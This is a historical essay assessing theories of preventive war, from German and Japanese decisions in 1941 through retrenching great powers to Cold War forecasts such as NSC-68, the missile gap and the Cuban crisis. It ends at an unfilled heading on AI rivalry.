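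Hitler's fear of Soviet growth also had a sound basis. The table uses estimates for 1938 from Mark Harrison's *The Economics of World War II* (1998).

| | Output, billions of dollars at 1990 prices | Population, millions |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 351 | 69 |
| Soviet Union | 359 | 167 |
| Britain | 284 | 48 |
| France | 186 | 42 |
| United States | 800 | 131 |

The Soviet and German economies were about the same size, but the average German produced well over twice as much as the average Soviet citizen. If Soviet output per person had risen to three quarters of Germany's 1938 level, the Soviet economy would have been about 1.8 times as large as Germany's was that year. The Soviet army was already growing quickly, from about 1.5 million men at the start of 1938 to about 5 million in June 1941.

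Hitler's belief that only war could help was the weak part of his forecast. Much western rearmament was a response to Germany. According to Hossbach's record, Hitler said that the world was expecting a German attack and increasing its countermeasures every year. He treated this as a reason to attack sooner, although a government that stopped threatening its neighbours could have expected them to spend less on arms. In Copeland's terms, Germany's early lead in arms looks like a power oscillation, which should not usually lead to a major war.

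Hitler's forecast about food and exports also proved wrong. West Germany was smaller than the Germany of 1937 and took in millions of refugees after 1945, yet its farm yields rose and it became one of the world's largest exporters. Hitler could not have counted on the open trade that the United States supported after the war, and many countries were closing their markets in the 1930s. But he had dismissed increased exports as "hardly likely" in a few sentences, while planning a war certain to cut Germany off from most of its overseas trade.

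### Soviet strength in June 1941

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. By then Hitler expected the United States to enter the war no later than 1942, and he wanted to defeat the Soviet Union first. On 3 July Franz Halder, the chief of the army general staff, wrote in his diary that it was probably no exaggeration to say the campaign had been won in two weeks.

In his entry for 11 August, however, Halder wrote that the Germans had underestimated the Russian colossus. They had expected about 200 enemy divisions and had now counted 360. Many were poorly armed and led, he added, but whenever the Germans destroyed a dozen, the Russians put up another dozen.

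German intelligence was further out on tanks. It credited the Soviet Union with about 10,000, when the true figure was nearer 23,000. In June 1942 Hitler visited Marshal Mannerheim, the Finnish commander, and a Finnish radio engineer secretly recorded part of their conversation. Hitler said that if anyone had told him a country could field 35,000 tanks, he would have called that person mad. (The Soviet Union had far fewer than that when Germany invaded, so he was now overestimating.)

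It isn't clear whether better figures on Soviet tanks would have stopped Hitler. He told Mannerheim he would have attacked all the more, because there was no alternative. But Heinz Guderian, a German tank general, reports in his memoirs that in August 1941 Hitler said he might never have started this war if he had believed the tank figures in Guderian's prewar book. Hitler's remark to Guderian came closer to the event, but Guderian wrote it down years later, after Germany had lost. The remark to Mannerheim survives on tape, though Hitler was then talking to an ally whom he wanted to keep fighting.

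The error in the number of divisions is especially damaging to Copeland's account. Some of the 360 did not exist on 22 June. The Soviet government formed them from the roughly five million reservists it had called up by the start of July. German leaders said they feared what such a large population could do over ten or twenty years, but they did not allow for the divisions it could raise in seven weeks. By Harrison's estimates, Soviet output fell by about a third between 1940 and 1942, as the Germans overran much of the country. Soviet factories still built about 24,000 tanks in 1942, roughly four times the German total.

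### Fearing Soviet growth while expecting collapse

A leader can consistently think that a rival is weak now and will be strong later, and anybody who favours a preventive war has to think so. Hitler had some evidence that the Soviet Union was weak. Stalin had purged the army in 1937 and 1938. Van Evera says that about half the officer corps was killed, though later research gives much lower figures and many dismissed officers returned to duty. In the winter of 1939–40 the Soviet army took more than three months to defeat Finland. Germany had beaten Russia in the First World War while also fighting in the west, and had just beaten France in six weeks.

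Foreign experts made much the same mistake. The day after the invasion, Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, told President Roosevelt that his army planners expected Germany to defeat the Soviet Union in one to three months. The German estimate was therefore poor but not absurd, judged by what people could reasonably have believed at the time.

German leaders' expectation that the Soviet Union would collapse is harder to excuse because their plan depended so heavily on it. If the Soviet Union survived the first campaign, Germany would face its full population and industry, with Britain still undefeated and the United States likely to join the war. Leaders who feared Soviet potential should have worried most about that possibility, but they left their army without enough winter clothing.

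Nazi ideology may explain why German leaders saw the Soviet Union as a deadly threat but also expected it to fall apart under attack. Hitler thought that Jews controlled the Soviet state and meant to destroy Germany. He also thought that Slavs were incapable of running a modern country. Jervis suggests that leaders who are pessimistic about the future exaggerate their present chances. That would explain both beliefs without any racism, and may well describe some of the generals. This matters for Copeland's theory because, under either explanation, German leaders' beliefs did not come simply from their reading of the balance of power.

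### Van Evera's test on Germany

Van Evera checked both countries for the aggression, distrust and haste that he expects from governments facing a closing window. He predicts that such governments will show more of all three than other governments do, and more than they do at other times, and that they will give the closing window as their reason.

Germany fits the theory well. In 1933 and 1935, while Germany was still rising and weaker than Britain and France, Hitler hid his aims and proclaimed his love of peace. Joseph Goebbels, his propaganda minister, later said that France should have attacked in those years, and that Germany got through the danger by keeping its opponents guessing about its aims. Once Germany was strong, Hitler turned to threats and then to war. Van Evera counts four German windows between 1938 and 1941, against France and Britain, then Britain alone, then the Soviet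 Union, and finally the United States. Hitler declared war on the United States on 11 December 1941 partly because he expected it to enter the war soon and wanted to sink its ships before it organized their defence.

The case also lets Van Evera compare his theory with ideology.

| German action | Window theory predicts it | Ideology predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Murder of the Jews | No | Yes |
| War on the Soviet Union | Yes | Yes |
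| War on France and the Low Countries | Yes | No |
| War on Britain | Yes | No |
| War on the United States | Yes | No |

He concludes that window theory better explains the shape of the war. Hitler had little desire to conquer western Europe and had hoped for a partnership with Britain, so he would have gone east if ideology alone had guided him.

But this scoring underrates ideology. Someone who wants to conquer the east and expects the western powers to interfere has good reason to fight them first. Hitler had said as much in 1934, when Germany was still the weaker side, and Van Evera quotes his view that defeating France made sense only as a means to expand elsewhere. Ideology can therefore explain why Hitler wanted a war that would include the west, and windows can explain why he struck when he did. The test gives good support to the claim about timing but much less to Copeland's theory,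 which requires fear of decline to have caused the war, not only hastened it.

### The Japanese navy's forecast

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937. In July 1941 it moved troops into southern Indochina to pressure the Dutch East Indies for oil, and the United States responded by cutting off Japan's oil. ibiblio's *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, one of a series of histories that former Japanese officers wrote for the American occupation authorities, says that the cutoff completely surprised the government and the high command.

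Japan's navy was briefly strong. Van Evera notes that it had begun a secret building programme in 1937, while the United States did not respond in earnest until France fell in 1940. The United States then moved a quarter of its Pacific fleet to the Atlantic in the spring of 1941. ibiblio's history *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War* gives the Japanese navy's forecasts of what would follow, but no ratio for 1942.

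| | Japanese fleet as a share of the American | Forecast of American aircraft production | Actual American production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1941 | 70–75 percent | | |
| 1942 | | 47,900 | About 47,800 |
| 1943 | About 50 percent | 85,000 | About 85,900 |
| 1944 | 30 percent or less | More than 100,000 | About 96,300 |

The Japanese forecasts of American aircraft production are too accurate to trust. They came within about one percent of the real totals, while the targets Roosevelt set in January 1942, 60,000 planes for that year and 125,000 for the next, were far off. Japanese officers are unlikely to have done so much better than the American president, and someone may have filled in the true numbers after the war.

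The ship forecasts use rounder numbers and are more believable. The Japanese navy knew that the United States had more than 1.9 million tons of warships under construction or planned, against less than 320,000 tons for Japan, and most of the American programme was public. The forecasts were right about American shipbuilding. Between the last day of 1942 and the end of 1943, the United States commissioned seven large aircraft carriers and nine light ones. Japan's next new large carrier was not ready until March 1944. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *World War II and Changing Conception Sea Power*, the Japanese navy began the war with at least 11 carriers and by the surrender had three, all in severe disrepair, and one seaworthy cruiser.

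Japanese naval leaders therefore judged the trend and depth of Japan's decline about as well as anyone could. They also expected Japan to decline whether or not it went to war.

### Oil and shipping

Japan's leaders were less sure when the oil would run out. In September 1941 Teiichi Suzuki, the head of the government's Planning Board, said in *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference* (1941) that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, however strictly the government rationed civilians. In November Hideki Tojo, by then prime minister, said the armed forces would have none in two years. Their dates were more than a year apart, but both were probably right that Japan could not hold out for long without new supplies.

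Japan planned to solve its oil shortage by going to war and capturing the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. On 30 October 1941 the Planning Board presented its oil estimates, which started from a stockpile of 8.4 million tons.

| Year of war | Expected output from captured fields, tons | Expected stock at the end of the year, tons |
|---|---|---|
| First | 850,000 | 2,550,000 |
| Second | 2,600,000 | 150,000 |
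| Third | 5,300,000 | 700,000 |

These figures imply that Japan would have used about 5 million tons in the second year, so a stock of 150,000 tons would have lasted eleven days. If the captured fields had produced 6 percent less than planned that year, Japan would have run out.

Japan obtained more crude oil than that from the East Indies. An Allied wartime estimate reproduced by History Commons put the amount at 11 million barrels in 1942 and 55 million in 1943, or very roughly 1.5 and 7.5 million tons. Japan's difficulty was getting the oil home. The Planning Board had assumed that Japan would lose between 800,000 and 1 million tons of merchant shipping a year. Actual losses were around 1 million tons in 1942, 1.8 million in 1943 and almost 4 million in 1944, and very little oil reached Japan in the last year of the war.

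The planners had some warning of this. In July the Cabinet Planning Board's *Resources Necessary to be Mobilized for the Execution of War* (1941) cautioned that ship losses would exceed shipbuilding unless Japan immediately won complete control of the sea and air bases in the south. Japan won most of that control within a few months, but American submarines kept sinking its ships.

### The studies that foresaw defeat

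Two groups working for the Japanese government studied how a war with the United States would go after its first year. One was at the Total War Research Institute, where some thirty young officials and officers played the part of a cabinet in the summer of 1941 and worked through such a war. They concluded that Japan would win early victories, run short of ships and materials, face a Soviet attack, and lose. They presented this to the real cabinet in late August. The writer Naoki Inose, who later interviewed some of them, reports that Tojo praised their work but told them that real wars do not go according to plan, and that Japan had beaten Russia in the war that began in 1904 without expecting to.

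The army had also asked a team of economists under Lieutenant Colonel Jiro Akimaru to compare the warring economies. They estimated that the United States and Britain together had about twenty times Japan's capacity for war. Hiromi Arisawa, one of the economists, recalled that the army's chief of staff, General Sugiyama, found no fault with the argument but ordered the copies burned because the conclusion went against national policy. The historian Kuniaki Makino has since found surviving copies and doubts this story. He thinks the gap between the two economies was well known in Tokyo, and that knowing about it may even have encouraged leaders to gamble, because those who expect slow, certain ruin may prefer a small chance of escape.

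The admirals' statements support Makino. On 1 November the navy minister, Shigetaro Shimada, told the government that the navy had a very good chance in the early fighting but could have little confidence in victory once the war entered its third year. Three days later Admiral Nagano, the naval chief of staff, said that Japan had no sure way to force the United States and Britain to submit, and that nobody could tell whether it would still have a chance of winning several years later.

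Japan's forecasts for the opening months were good overall. The army expected to take the Philippines in 53 days, Malaya in 100 and the Dutch East Indies in 150. It needed about 150 days for the Philippines, 70 for Malaya and 92 for the Dutch East Indies, but the whole campaign took five months, as planned.

### Why Japan attacked anyway

In the earlier example of Arden and Belmar, fighting now was worth 1.4 because one war settled who held the province in both periods. Japan could not settle anything this way because it could not reach American shipyards. If Arden's war drags on into the second period, Arden has a 0.7 chance of holding the province now and only a 0.3 chance later. War is then worth 1.0, while waiting is worth up to 1.3. Japan's navy forecast that it would fall to 30 percent of American strength by 1944. This was a reason to start any war early, but a stronger reason to avoid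 a war that might still be going on in 1944.

Japan's leaders hoped that the United States would tire of the war and accept a settlement. The attack on Pearl Harbor made this far less likely. Even in 1943, the United States was sending only about 15 percent of its war resources to the Pacific, so it could have fought much harder if necessary.

Japanese leaders also found peace unattractive. In November Japan offered to pull its troops out of southern Indochina if the United States would restore trade and supply oil. The American reply of 26 November demanded that Japan withdraw from all of China. Japanese leaders took this to include Manchuria, which Japan had held since 1931. The president of the Privy Council said that conceding more would give up everything Japan had gained since its war with China in 1894. Tojo had also argued in September that the United States would use any agreement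 to grow stronger and then attack. But he predicted that if Japan "just sat tight", it would become a "third-class nation" within two or three years. Japan's defeat left it with less territory than it would have kept by accepting the American terms.

Van Evera finds that Japan's conduct matches three of his predictions. Its leaders attacked, distrusted any settlement and hurried. They did so more as their window of opportunity seemed to close, and they gave that window as their reason. On 23 October Sugiyama refused to spend four or five days on further study. A week later two ministers asked for one more day to think, and Tojo insisted on a decision within two days even if they had to meet all night. Van Evera says the leaders apparently never seriously discussed whether Japan could win. Shimada's and Nagano's statements show that the leaders did raise the question, but nobody made the decision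 depend on the answer.

Van Evera thinks other explanations of the attack are too weak to stand alone, since Japan was taking on a country with ten times its industrial power. He may underrate Japan's ambition. In July 1940, a year before the oil embargo, the army general staff was already urging Japan to "grasp the favorable opportunity" to build a self-sufficient economic sphere in Asia while Europe was at war. Fear of decline explains Japan's rush to war in the autumn of 1941 better than it explains why Japan wanted the territory.

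He suggests that if Japan had waited until spring 1942, it might never have gone to war. Japanese planning assumed that Germany would win in Europe. On 5 November 1941 Sugiyama told the Emperor's conference that the Soviet army had suffered severe losses and that Soviet arms production had fallen enormously. The Soviet counterattack outside Moscow began on 5 December, two days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

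## Declining powers that did not fight

Copeland's cases, Van Evera's list of preventive wars, and the records from Germany and Japan come almost entirely from governments that went to war or came close to it. This biases the sample in two ways.

One bias concerns how often decline leads to war, which can't be worked out from a list of wars alone. Suppose declining powers began nine of ten major wars. If great powers went into serious decline 18 times in the same period, half of those declines ended in a major war. If there were 180 such declines, one in twenty did.

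The other bias affects how accurate governments' estimates appear. In the simplest version of the Arden example, war was worth fighting only if the chance of winning would otherwise fall by more than 0.3. Suppose that thirty governments each face a true fall of 0.2. Ten estimate it at 0.05, ten at 0.2 and ten at 0.35, so their average estimate is right. Only the last ten attack, and a historian who studies just those wars will find that every attacker exaggerated its decline.

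German and Japanese errors therefore can't show that declining powers usually misjudge their decline. They are better evidence about governments that have already decided to fight. To check the judgment of other declining powers, we can look at countries that stayed at peace and compare what their leaders feared with what happened.

### Great powers that lost their rank

In *Graceful Decline* (2011), MacDonald and Parent looked for every case since 1870 in which a great power lost a place in the great powers' GDP ranking for at least five years. They found 18. In 11 to 15 of these, the declining power retrenched, cutting commitments and costs instead of fighting. *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, their International Security summary for policymakers, reports that war broke out close to the change of rank in one to four cases.

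| Over five years | Declining great powers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Military personnel | Down 0.8 percent | Up 2.1 percent (powers not in decline) |
| Military spending | Up 2.2 percent | Up 8.4 percent (powers not in decline) |
| New alliance agreements | 3.6 (large declines only) | 1.75 (average great power) |

Declining powers were also 26 percent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state.

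War in one to four cases out of 18 is a rate of 6 to 22 percent. A low rate is not surprising, because great powers are at peace with each other most of the time. By the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow's count of wars since 1648, great powers began 49 wars in a combined 1,259 years as great powers. At that rate, a great power has about an 18 percent chance of starting a war in any five years. The comparison is rough because the two studies count different things, but it gives no sign that decline made war much more or much less likely.

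MacDonald and Parent also claim that retrenchment works. Six of the 15 powers that retrenched regained their old rank, and none of the others did. But if the higher count of 15 is right, only three did not retrench. If six recoveries were distributed at random among the 18 cases, there would be about a 27 percent chance that all six fell among the 15 that retrenched. Powers with good prospects may also find it easier to retrench.

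MacDonald and Parent, in *Twilight of the Titans* (2018), reduced the list to 16 cases and added six case studies. According to Ma Xiangbo (马相伯, 2020), in *衰落大国战略收缩的机理*, they measured the depth of a decline by how far the country's share of the great powers' combined GDP fell over the next five years. A fall of under 2 percentage points was mild, 2 to 4 was moderate, and more than 4 was severe. They expected mild decline to lead to cuts at home, and steeper decline to lead to changes abroad as well.

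The two severe declines among the case studies, Russia from 1903 and France from 1925, fit least well. Russia avoided deep reform at home, and France could not build alliances strong enough to contain a recovering Germany. French leaders had feared that recovery since 1919, and they were right about the trend and eventually about German intentions. France kept the peace while its army was still stronger than Germany's, but Germany conquered France in 1940.

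Ma objects that the book assumes declining powers will retrench and explains how, but not when they would choose preventive war instead. He points to Britain in 1946 and the Soviet Union in 1987, which both score as unusually belligerent, although neither started a preventive war. The Soviet score is a reason to doubt the scoring, because in December 1987 the Soviet government signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of its missiles.

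A bigger problem with using these cases against Copeland is that the list over-represents powers that waited. It includes a state only after another country has overtaken it, but his theory says that a dominant state will attack before that happens. If Arden attacked in year four, while it still led, it would never be counted. Zelikow (2019), in *Decline or Renewal?*, complains that Germany in 1914 is missing for this reason.

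### What the other studies measured

Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, found that one leading power very rarely overtakes another. Such changes seldom result from different rates of economic growth and have mostly happened peacefully. These changes have more often resulted from wars than caused them. Lebow and Valentino also found that war rarely settles the conflicts of interest that a shift in power creates, which counts against the fifth judgement in a fear of decline, that fighting now would improve matters.

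Lebow and Valentino measured power by multiplying GDP by population. On this measure, Russia became Europe's leading power in the early 1700s, and no country passed it until the United States did in 1895. People at the time thought France was the leading power until 1815, and then Britain. In *The Past and Future of War* (2010), Lebow attributes the mismatch to how much governments chose to spend on their armies. Frederick the Great, for example, spent over 75 percent of Prussia's income on his army.

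The mismatch matters because leaders fear the power they can see. Measured by GDP times population, Russia had outranked Germany ever since Germany was unified in 1871, so a change in rank can't explain the alarm in Berlin in 1914. The small number of transitions on this measure is weak evidence about how often leaders expected one.

Lebow then tried to establish why states went to war by assigning one or more motives to whoever started each of 94 wars since 1648. Each war involved a great, rising or dominant power and killed at least 1,000 people in combat.

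| Motive | Times coded | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 62 | 58 percent |
| Security | 19 | 18 percent |
| Revenge | 11 | 10 percent |
| Material interest | 8 | 7 percent |
| Other | 7 | 7 percent |

Preventive wars are only some of the 19 cases Lebow classed under security, which also include preemptive attacks and wars to protect a regime. If he is right, fear of decline has caused few wars. But he read the histories and assigned the motives himself, and his theory says that states fight mainly for standing. He did try not to favor that theory. For example, he thinks standing mattered most to Germany and Austria in 1914, but he gave security equal weight because other scholars disagree.

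Copeland can object that his theory covers only major wars. Lebow, using a slightly different definition, counts nine such wars, which account for about 90 percent of the casualties in wars involving great powers. He attributes six of them to miscalculated escalation, in which a state attacked a weak opponent and was surprised when other powers joined in. The First World War is one of the six, so that count depends partly on how July 1914 is interpreted, which Copeland and Trachtenberg still dispute.

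Lebow's figures support Copeland on one point, since dominant powers started a war about once every ten years and ordinary great powers about once every 26. But Lebow recognizes only two dominant powers after 1658, France until 1815 and the United States from 1917, and he thinks such states fight to dominate everyone else. He reserves the term "declining power" for countries like the Ottoman Empire that historians agree were well past their peak, so Germany in 1914 was neither dominant nor declining by his definitions.

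Bell and Johnson's *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) comes closest of the statistical studies to measuring expectations. They built a model that forecasts how strong each state will become, and used its forecasts in place of leaders' expectations. When a state's expected chance of winning a future war rose, other states became more likely to attack it.

This is good evidence for Copeland's side, because if most windows were imaginary, wars should not correlate with shifts that a statistical model can predict. It is also compatible with all the peaceful declines. If an expected shift doubles the yearly risk of war between two countries from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, about 998 of every 1,000 such pairs will still avoid war that year.

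| Study | What counts as decline | Does it measure leaders' beliefs? |
|---|---|---|
| MacDonald and Parent | Losing a place in GDP for five years or more | No |
| Lebow and Valentino | Losing the lead in GDP times population | No, though Lebow compares it with perceived power |
| Lebow | Historians' view that a former great power was weakening | It infers motives from histories |
| Bell and Johnson | A rival's rising chance of winning a future war, as forecast by a model | No, only what someone with the data could have expected |

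Zelikow, a historian who has served in several American administrations, thinks researchers should start from beliefs, by going through each great power's history and noting every serious debate it had about its own decline. MacDonald and Parent's list contains no American cases, because the United States has never lost its place by their measure. Yet Samuel Huntington counted five waves of American worry about decline between the 1950s and 1988, and Zelikow adds at least two earlier ones and one or two since.

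China is also missing from the list. During the famine and industrial collapse of 1958 to 1962, its government became more aggressive, breaking with the Soviet Union and attacking India. After the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution, by contrast, it sought better relations with the United States. Zelikow still expects that a longer list would support MacDonald and Parent's main argument. He may be right, but nobody has compiled one to check.

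### Recognizing a deep decline in advance

Copeland's answer to all these peaceful cases is that most declines are neither deep nor inevitable. Britain fell one place in the great-power ranking in 1872, a mild decline by MacDonald and Parent's own measure. France in 1893 was not the strongest military power in Europe. His theory doesn't predict a major war in either case, so the absence of one is not evidence against it.

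This is a fair reply, but it works only if one can tell which declines are deep and inevitable before seeing whether a war follows. Otherwise one could call any decline deep if it ended in war and shallow if it didn't.

One of the two signs Copeland offers is a strong army combined with a smaller population and territory than the rival's. Anyone can check this with an atlas and a census, but it tends to stay true for decades. Germany was smaller than Russia in 1871, 1890 and 1914, so an observer can't tell from the difference in size which year is the dangerous one.

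The other sign, stagnation, is much harder to see at the time. In 1988, a few years before Japan's long slump began, the former American official Clyde Prestowitz said that the American century was over and that Japan was emerging as a major superpower.

The Soviet Union in the 1980s is the most awkward case for Copeland's theory. Copeland thinks that in a bipolar system even a near-equal may attack, and the Soviet Union was roughly the military equal of the only other superpower, the United States. It also had both signs of deep decline, since its economy was much smaller than the American one and was falling further behind in technology. Yet its leaders withdrew from Afghanistan, cut their forces and gave up control of Eastern Europe.

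Copeland can reply that an attack would have brought nuclear retaliation, so war could not have improved Soviet chances of survival. That seems right, but it means that a deep decline isn't enough to cause a major war between nuclear powers, and the theory explains much less about the present than about 1914.

Soviet leaders also seem to have made the opposite mistake from the one Van Evera warns about. Mikhail Gorbachev thought that reform and better relations with the West would revive the country, but it broke up in 1991. His reforms contributed to the breakup, so we can't know how long an unreformed Soviet Union would have lasted. Few Western experts foresaw the collapse either. If neither the Soviet government nor its enemies could recognize such a deep decline six years ahead, it is hard to see how a chancellor could be sure of one twenty years ahead.

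In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, Randall Schweller argues that a declining state's response depends on its own type of government. He claims that authoritarian leaders have preferred preventive war when their countries declined, and that no democracy has ever started one. Declining democracies have accommodated the rising state, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength, depending on the challenger's type of government. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 looks like an exception, although Iraq was never going to overtake the United States.

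Schweller's argument is difficult to reconcile with a theory based on the balance of power alone. But MacDonald and Parent found that democracies and non-democracies were about equally likely to retrench, and the Soviet Union was not a democracy when it chose to withdraw.

### NSC-68 and the danger year of 1954

During the Cold War, American governments predicted, with dates and numbers, the dangers they feared. Because the war they feared never came, researchers can check those predictions against later records.

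The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, several years earlier than most American officials had expected. Truman ordered a policy review, and Paul Nitze, a State Department official, oversaw the drafting of the resulting paper, the National Security Council's secret *NSC 68* (1950). According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the paper unnerved Truman.

Nitze's team warned that within four or five years the Soviet Union would be able to launch a devastating surprise attack. They settled on mid-1954, when they expected it to have 200 bombs. As the forecast in *Excerpts from NSC-68* explains, they assumed that 40 to 60 percent of the bombs sent would hit their targets, so 200 bombs meant about 100 hits. The table compares their figures with the later estimates of Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, who specialize in counting nuclear weapons, and with American figures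 that the government has since declassified. (The later figures are annual, so they don't match the mid-year forecasts exactly.)

| | Soviet bombs, forecast in 1950 | Soviet bombs, later estimate | American bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 10–20 | 5 | 299 |
| 1951 | 25–40 | 25 | 438 |
| 1952 | 45–90 | 50 | 841 |
| 1953 | 70–135 | 120 | 1,169 |
| 1954 | 200 | 150 | 1,703 |

The Soviet stockpile reached 200 about a year later than forecast. That is impressive accuracy for a forecast about a secret programme made less than a year after its first test.

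The drafters judged the Soviet Union's ability to deliver the bombs less accurately. They thought it already had more than enough aircraft to do so, but its main bomber, the Tu-4, a copy of the American B-29, could reach most of the United States only on one-way missions.

Whether the United States was declining depends on which measure in the table one uses. Its lead over the Soviet Union shrank as a ratio, from about 60 to 1 in 1950 to 11 to 1 in 1954, but grew in absolute terms, from about 300 bombs to over 1,500. Instead of either measure, Nitze's team worried about the point at which the Soviet Union could wreck the United States no matter what the Americans had left to hit back with.

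NSC 68 did not present the danger as inevitable. It predicted that the danger would come by 1954 if American programmes stayed as they were, and argued that a build-up "might put off for some time the date" when a surprise attack would look attractive to Soviet leaders. Truman did little about the paper until North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. He then approved it and, according to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, decided to triple the next year's defence budget.

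The year 1954 is an imperfect test of the forecast because the build-up had changed the conditions under which it was made. By 1953 American planners had become calmer. In a policy paper from around then, which Alpha History reproduces, they judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to start a general war deliberately before mid-1955. Their reasons were the doubtful prospect of a Soviet victory, American power to retaliate, unrest in Eastern Europe and the change of leadership in Moscow. The build-up partly explains the first two. But the leadership changed because Stalin died of a stroke in March 1953, which nobody could have forecast in 1950.

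### Americans who wanted to attack first

The same trend led some American strategists to a more drastic conclusion. According to The American Interest (2018), they and the British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted a preventive war before the Soviet Union had usable nuclear weapons. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel peace, and the State Department disowned him. A week later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to.

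Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) shows that discussion of preventive war extended beyond a few outspoken officers. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that an endless arms race might force Americans to consider whether they had a duty to future generations to start a war at the best moment. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested considering whether to provoke a war before the Soviet hydrogen bomb became a real menace. The army's chief of staff, General Ridgway, objected that this was contrary to everything the country stood for. By the end of the year Eisenhower had approved a policy that ruled out preventive war.

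Trachtenberg's account fits Van Evera's window theory well, and the United States in these years was Van Evera's third test of the theory. American leaders avoided widening the Korean War in the winter of 1950–51, when they thought they were unready for war with the Soviet Union. They took a harder line in 1953, once the new weapons had arrived, but did not go beyond talk.

Copeland would attribute American restraint to the country's lead in economic and potential power, which made the build-up proposed in NSC-68 affordable. Schweller would attribute it to democracy, and Ridgway's objection seems to support him.

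American leaders also had a more practical reason not to attack the Soviet Union. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that if the planned atomic attack hit all seventy target cities, it would kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee did not think this would make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning Western Europe. Japanese leaders received similar warnings in 1941 and attacked anyway, but American leaders could heed theirs because they had a tolerable alternative.

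The advocates of preventive war correctly predicted that American safety from attack would erode. By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union could destroy the United States, and no build-up had prevented it. As far as anyone can tell, the advocates were wrong that this vulnerability would lead to an attack or make the Soviet Union impossible to contain.

The qualification "as far as anyone can tell" matters because even if the risk of nuclear war had been 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one for forty years would have been about 67 percent (0.99⁴⁰). The peace is better evidence against the view that war was nearly certain, since at 10 percent a year that chance would have been about 1.5 percent.

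### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. American intelligence agencies began to predict how many such missiles the Soviet Union would have. The government has since declassified their estimates.

| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles expected |
|---|---|
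| December 1957 | 500 by mid-1962 at the latest |
| February 1960 | 140–200 by mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | By mid-1961: 200 (Air Force), 150 (CIA), 50 (Army and Navy) |
| September 1961 | 10–25 already in place |

The main base had four operational launchers in 1961, so the February 1960 estimate was 35 to 50 times the true number. Ten years earlier, the country that made this estimate had predicted the size of the Soviet bomb stockpile to within a third.

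The analysts had little evidence. American spy planes had photographed only part of Soviet territory, so they estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could build if the government made a serious effort. The government had decided not to, because the first Soviet missile was huge and took hours to prepare for launch, and Soviet leaders preferred to wait for a better one. Khrushchev meanwhile boasted that his factories were turning out rockets like sausages.

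In the August 1960 row, the Air Force, which wanted more American bombers and missiles, gave the highest figure. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest and were the least wrong. When reading a government's estimate of its own decline, it therefore helps to know which department wrote it.

President Eisenhower doubted that the United States was behind the Soviet Union in missiles, but John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960 and won. In 1961 the first satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union was behind. By the end of that year the United States had dozens of intercontinental missiles on land and at least 80 shorter-range ones on submarines.

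Nobody started a war over the nonexistent missile gap, although Kennedy sped up missile production. If a war had begun in 1960, historians might still cite the February estimate as proof that American leaders had good reason to fear decline, because they would have no peacetime count of Soviet missiles for mid-1961 to compare it with.

### Berlin and Cuba

Copeland traces the Cold War to American fear of decline. In *The Origins of Major War*, he argues that Truman took a hard line in 1945 because a recovering Soviet Union would otherwise have grown too strong, and that Truman knew the policy would worsen relations. He attributes the three great crises that followed to power oscillations, or temporary swings in strength.

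| Crisis | Who expected to lose ground, in Copeland's account | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin, 1948 | Soviet Union | The western powers were rebuilding western Germany |
| Berlin, 1961 | Soviet Union | East Germans were leaving in huge numbers |
| Cuba, 1962 | United States | Soviet missiles in Cuba would soon be ready to fire |

The Soviet Union feared in 1948 that a West German state would recover, rearm and attack it, and this was partly correct. Stalin blockaded West Berlin to stop the creation of that state, and failed. West Germany recovered quickly, and in 1955 it joined NATO and began to rearm, but it never attacked the Soviet Union.

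By 1961 East Germany had clearly been losing people for over a decade. Some 200,000 had left the year before, and about 30,000 left in July alone, many of them young and skilled. The decline looked inevitable, since a communist government could hardly match West German wages. Then in August the East Germans built a wall, and the flow almost stopped. The wall was brutal, but it shows that a government can be right about a trend and still have overlooked a way to end it without war.

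The Cuban crisis is harder to fit into the theory. *Nuclear Crises, 1961–1963*, a chapter in the Nitze biography, says that this crisis and the 1961 Berlin crisis came very close to nuclear war. In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missiles under construction in Cuba. Copeland holds that Kennedy accepted a serious risk of war because the missiles would shift the balance against the United States once they were ready. American officials' haste fits this explanation, since they did argue about how many days they had.

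The recordings of their meetings don't support the rest so clearly. On the first day the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, asked how much the missiles changed the strategic balance. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, replied that the Joint Chiefs thought they changed it substantially, but that he thought they did not change it at all. Kennedy said it made little difference whether a missile came from the Soviet Union or from ninety miles away. He seems to have worried more about how letting the missiles stay would look to allies and voters. That is in some sense a fear of losing power, though counting weapons would not measure that kind of power.

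Berlin and Cuba can also be read as gambits by a Soviet Union that thought it was gaining, as The American Interest does. Khrushchev did talk that way, and the Soviet economy had grown quickly in the 1950s. But he knew how few missiles he had. Putting medium-range missiles in Cuba was a cheap way for a country that was behind to threaten American cities, and he also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion. He could have believed that the Soviet Union was gaining over decades while knowing that it was badly behind in 1962.

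After Khrushchev withdrew the missiles, the Soviet Union went back to building them at home. It passed the United States in land-based intercontinental missiles around 1970.

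## What the record implies for fears of decline in an AI rivalry

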